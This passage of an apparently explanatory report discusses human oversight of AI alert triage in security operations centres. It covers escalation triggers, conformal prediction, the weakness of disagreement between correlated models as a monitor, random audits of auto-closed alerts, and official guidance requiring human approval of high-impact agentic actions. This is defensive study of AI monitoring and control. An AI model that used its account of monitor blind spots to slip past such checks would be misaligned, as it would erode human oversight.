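### Reasons to ask besides low confidence

A confident model can be wrong, so a SOC also needs reasons to involve a person that don't depend on the model's confidence.

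**Missing evidence.** An alert should go to a person if the software couldn't get a record it needed, for example because a server had stopped sending logs. AIDA's Judge can order another search in that case. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) instead describes a model trained on examples labelled "yes", "no" and "to be determined", so it can learn to recognise insufficient evidence. It might learn to answer "to be determined" for a spreadsheet alert that doesn't show where the file came from, even if most such alerts are harmless.

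Sometimes the missing fact isn't in any log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a field study in a SOC where an AI companion gathered evidence and drafted reports, but analysts made the final decision because that decision depended on local knowledge. Analysts could also choose not to use the companion on a ticket.

A rule can send every alert about critical machines to a person. Canale's recommended design uses a risk score instead, and ordinary code sends any alert scoring 0.9 or more to an analyst without passing it to the model. Together with another rule for rare, severe signals, this sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts whatever the model's verdict. The outcome of the other 25 depended on the model, which dismissed none of them, though it dismissed four attacks in a later test on new simulated data.

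Under the cost rule, a critical machine isn't always a reason to wait. Suppose a successful attack on a domain controller would cost $5 million and the delay $250,000, while wrongly isolating the machine would cost $500,000. The closing threshold falls to about one in 106,000, so almost nothing should close automatically. But the threshold for acting also falls, from 94% to 40%, because a miss or a delay is now so expensive.

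**Novelty.** Software should ask a person about activity unlike anything in its training data. Singh and colleagues use conformal prediction, which can label an alert as an attack, harmless, both or neither. Suppose a model gave 99% of past attack alerts an attack probability of at least 0.7, and 99% of past harmless alerts a probability of at most 0.2. A new alert with a probability of 0.5 would be unusual for either group, so the method would return neither label and the alert would go to a person.

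The method needs separate limits for attacks and harmless alerts. Singh and colleagues note that a system with a single limit can be right on 90% of all cases but on under 1% of the rare ones. Separate limits need enough labelled attacks, at least 99 for a 99% limit. Because the limits apply to the model's own probabilities, an unfamiliar attack that the model rates as very probably benign still gets the single label "benign".

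Monitoring many alerts together can reveal a change that no single alert shows. In *PACT*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) watch for a shift in a classifier's scores and then ask analysts to label more alerts. The method selects alerts near the decision threshold and those with the highest scores, so it won't find attacks with very low scores.

When two systems give different verdicts on an alert, at least one is wrong, so a person could review it. But systems built on the same model may make the same mistake. In the main AIDA test, the Strategist and the Judge disagreed on 31 alerts, all benign, and agreed on all 7 missed attacks. Sending the disagreements to a person would have added 31 reviews without catching any attacks. A classifier trained on different data would probably be a better second check.

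Each trigger adds work. If four triggers each fire independently on 5% of alerts, together they send about 18.5% to a person. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that is 1,855 reviews, or about 618 hours at 20 minutes each. A SOC should therefore record what each trigger finds and, after a fair test, drop any that produce only harmless alerts.

### Random audits of closed alerts

An attack that looks ordinary may not set off any trigger, so a SOC also needs to reopen some closed alerts. In a random audit, analysts investigate a sample of closed alerts without first seeing the software's verdict. The sample has to include alerts the software closed with high confidence, because nobody would otherwise question them.

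Audits can find common mistakes, but they need very large samples to show that mistakes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.024% of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would have to check about 12,750 closed alerts and find no attacks. At 20 minutes each, this would take 4,250 hours. Most SOCs can't verify the closing threshold in the worked example this way, which is a reason to let software close only the types of alert for which it can confirm a harmless cause.

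A SOC can learn more from the same number of audits by checking a larger share of the risky closures. Suppose the software closes 9,000 alerts a week, 500 of them after searches that returned nothing. Analysts audit 100 of those 500 and 100 of the other 8,500. If they find three attacks in the first sample, the best estimate is 15 attacks among the 500. If they find none in the second, the 8,500 could still include as many as 250. The team now knows that closing alerts after empty searches is unsafe, but it can't yet tell whether the other closures are.

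Auditors miss attacks too, so these estimates will tend to be low. Adding staged attacks to the sample shows how many the auditors miss.

### Official guidance on automatic responses

Official guidance asks for human approval mainly where an action is hard to undo or would do a lot of harm if wrong. In May 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to CISA (2026). It covers AI agents in general, not only those in a SOC. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice that people should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. According to TechInformed, the agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

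The Australian Signals Directorate's own guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, allows more autonomy in incident response. It suggests that AI can run several playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with human oversight for high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose a response for a person to review. Destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data, need human approval.

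The same document also recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, this covers almost every mitigation, since even blocking an address changes the state of a network. Requiring approval that often would be hard to combine with playbooks that run at machine speed. A SOC can do both by having people approve a playbook and its limits in advance, then requiring approval during an incident only for high-impact actions.

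After the July 2026 intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses of AI and give it more autonomy only as their confidence and testing improve. It also wants people to be able to review AI-driven actions and reverse them where necessary. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to document when an AI agent must escalate and who is accountable for its decisions.

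This advice fits the cost rule's treatment of wrongful actions but helps less with wrongful closures. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, so it doesn't look like a high-impact action, even when it lets an attack continue. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gradually gains confidence that its platform can suppress false positives. The scenario doesn't mention checking the suppressed alerts for attacks.

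### Deciding whether to report an incident

Reporting laws set deadlines, but the decision to report depends on judgements that software can't make from logs alone. The ICO's 72-hour deadline applies only if a breach might put people at risk. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident once it decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors.

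A model can count the affected records and draft the notification, but it can't reliably determine whether a leaked address would endanger someone hiding from a violent partner, or whether investors would care about two days of lost sales. The duty to notify also falls on the organisation, so a named person should decide whether to notify and record the reasons. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends that responders check AI-drafted incident updates before sending them.

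Automation can make it unclear when the reporting deadline starts to run. If software identifies a breach at 03:00 on Saturday and nobody reads the alert until Monday, a regulator may ask why the organisation didn't count from Saturday. Under a cautious playbook, the organisation would count from the software's first verdict and page the person responsible for reporting. If the software closes the alert by mistake, nobody considers whether to report the breach.
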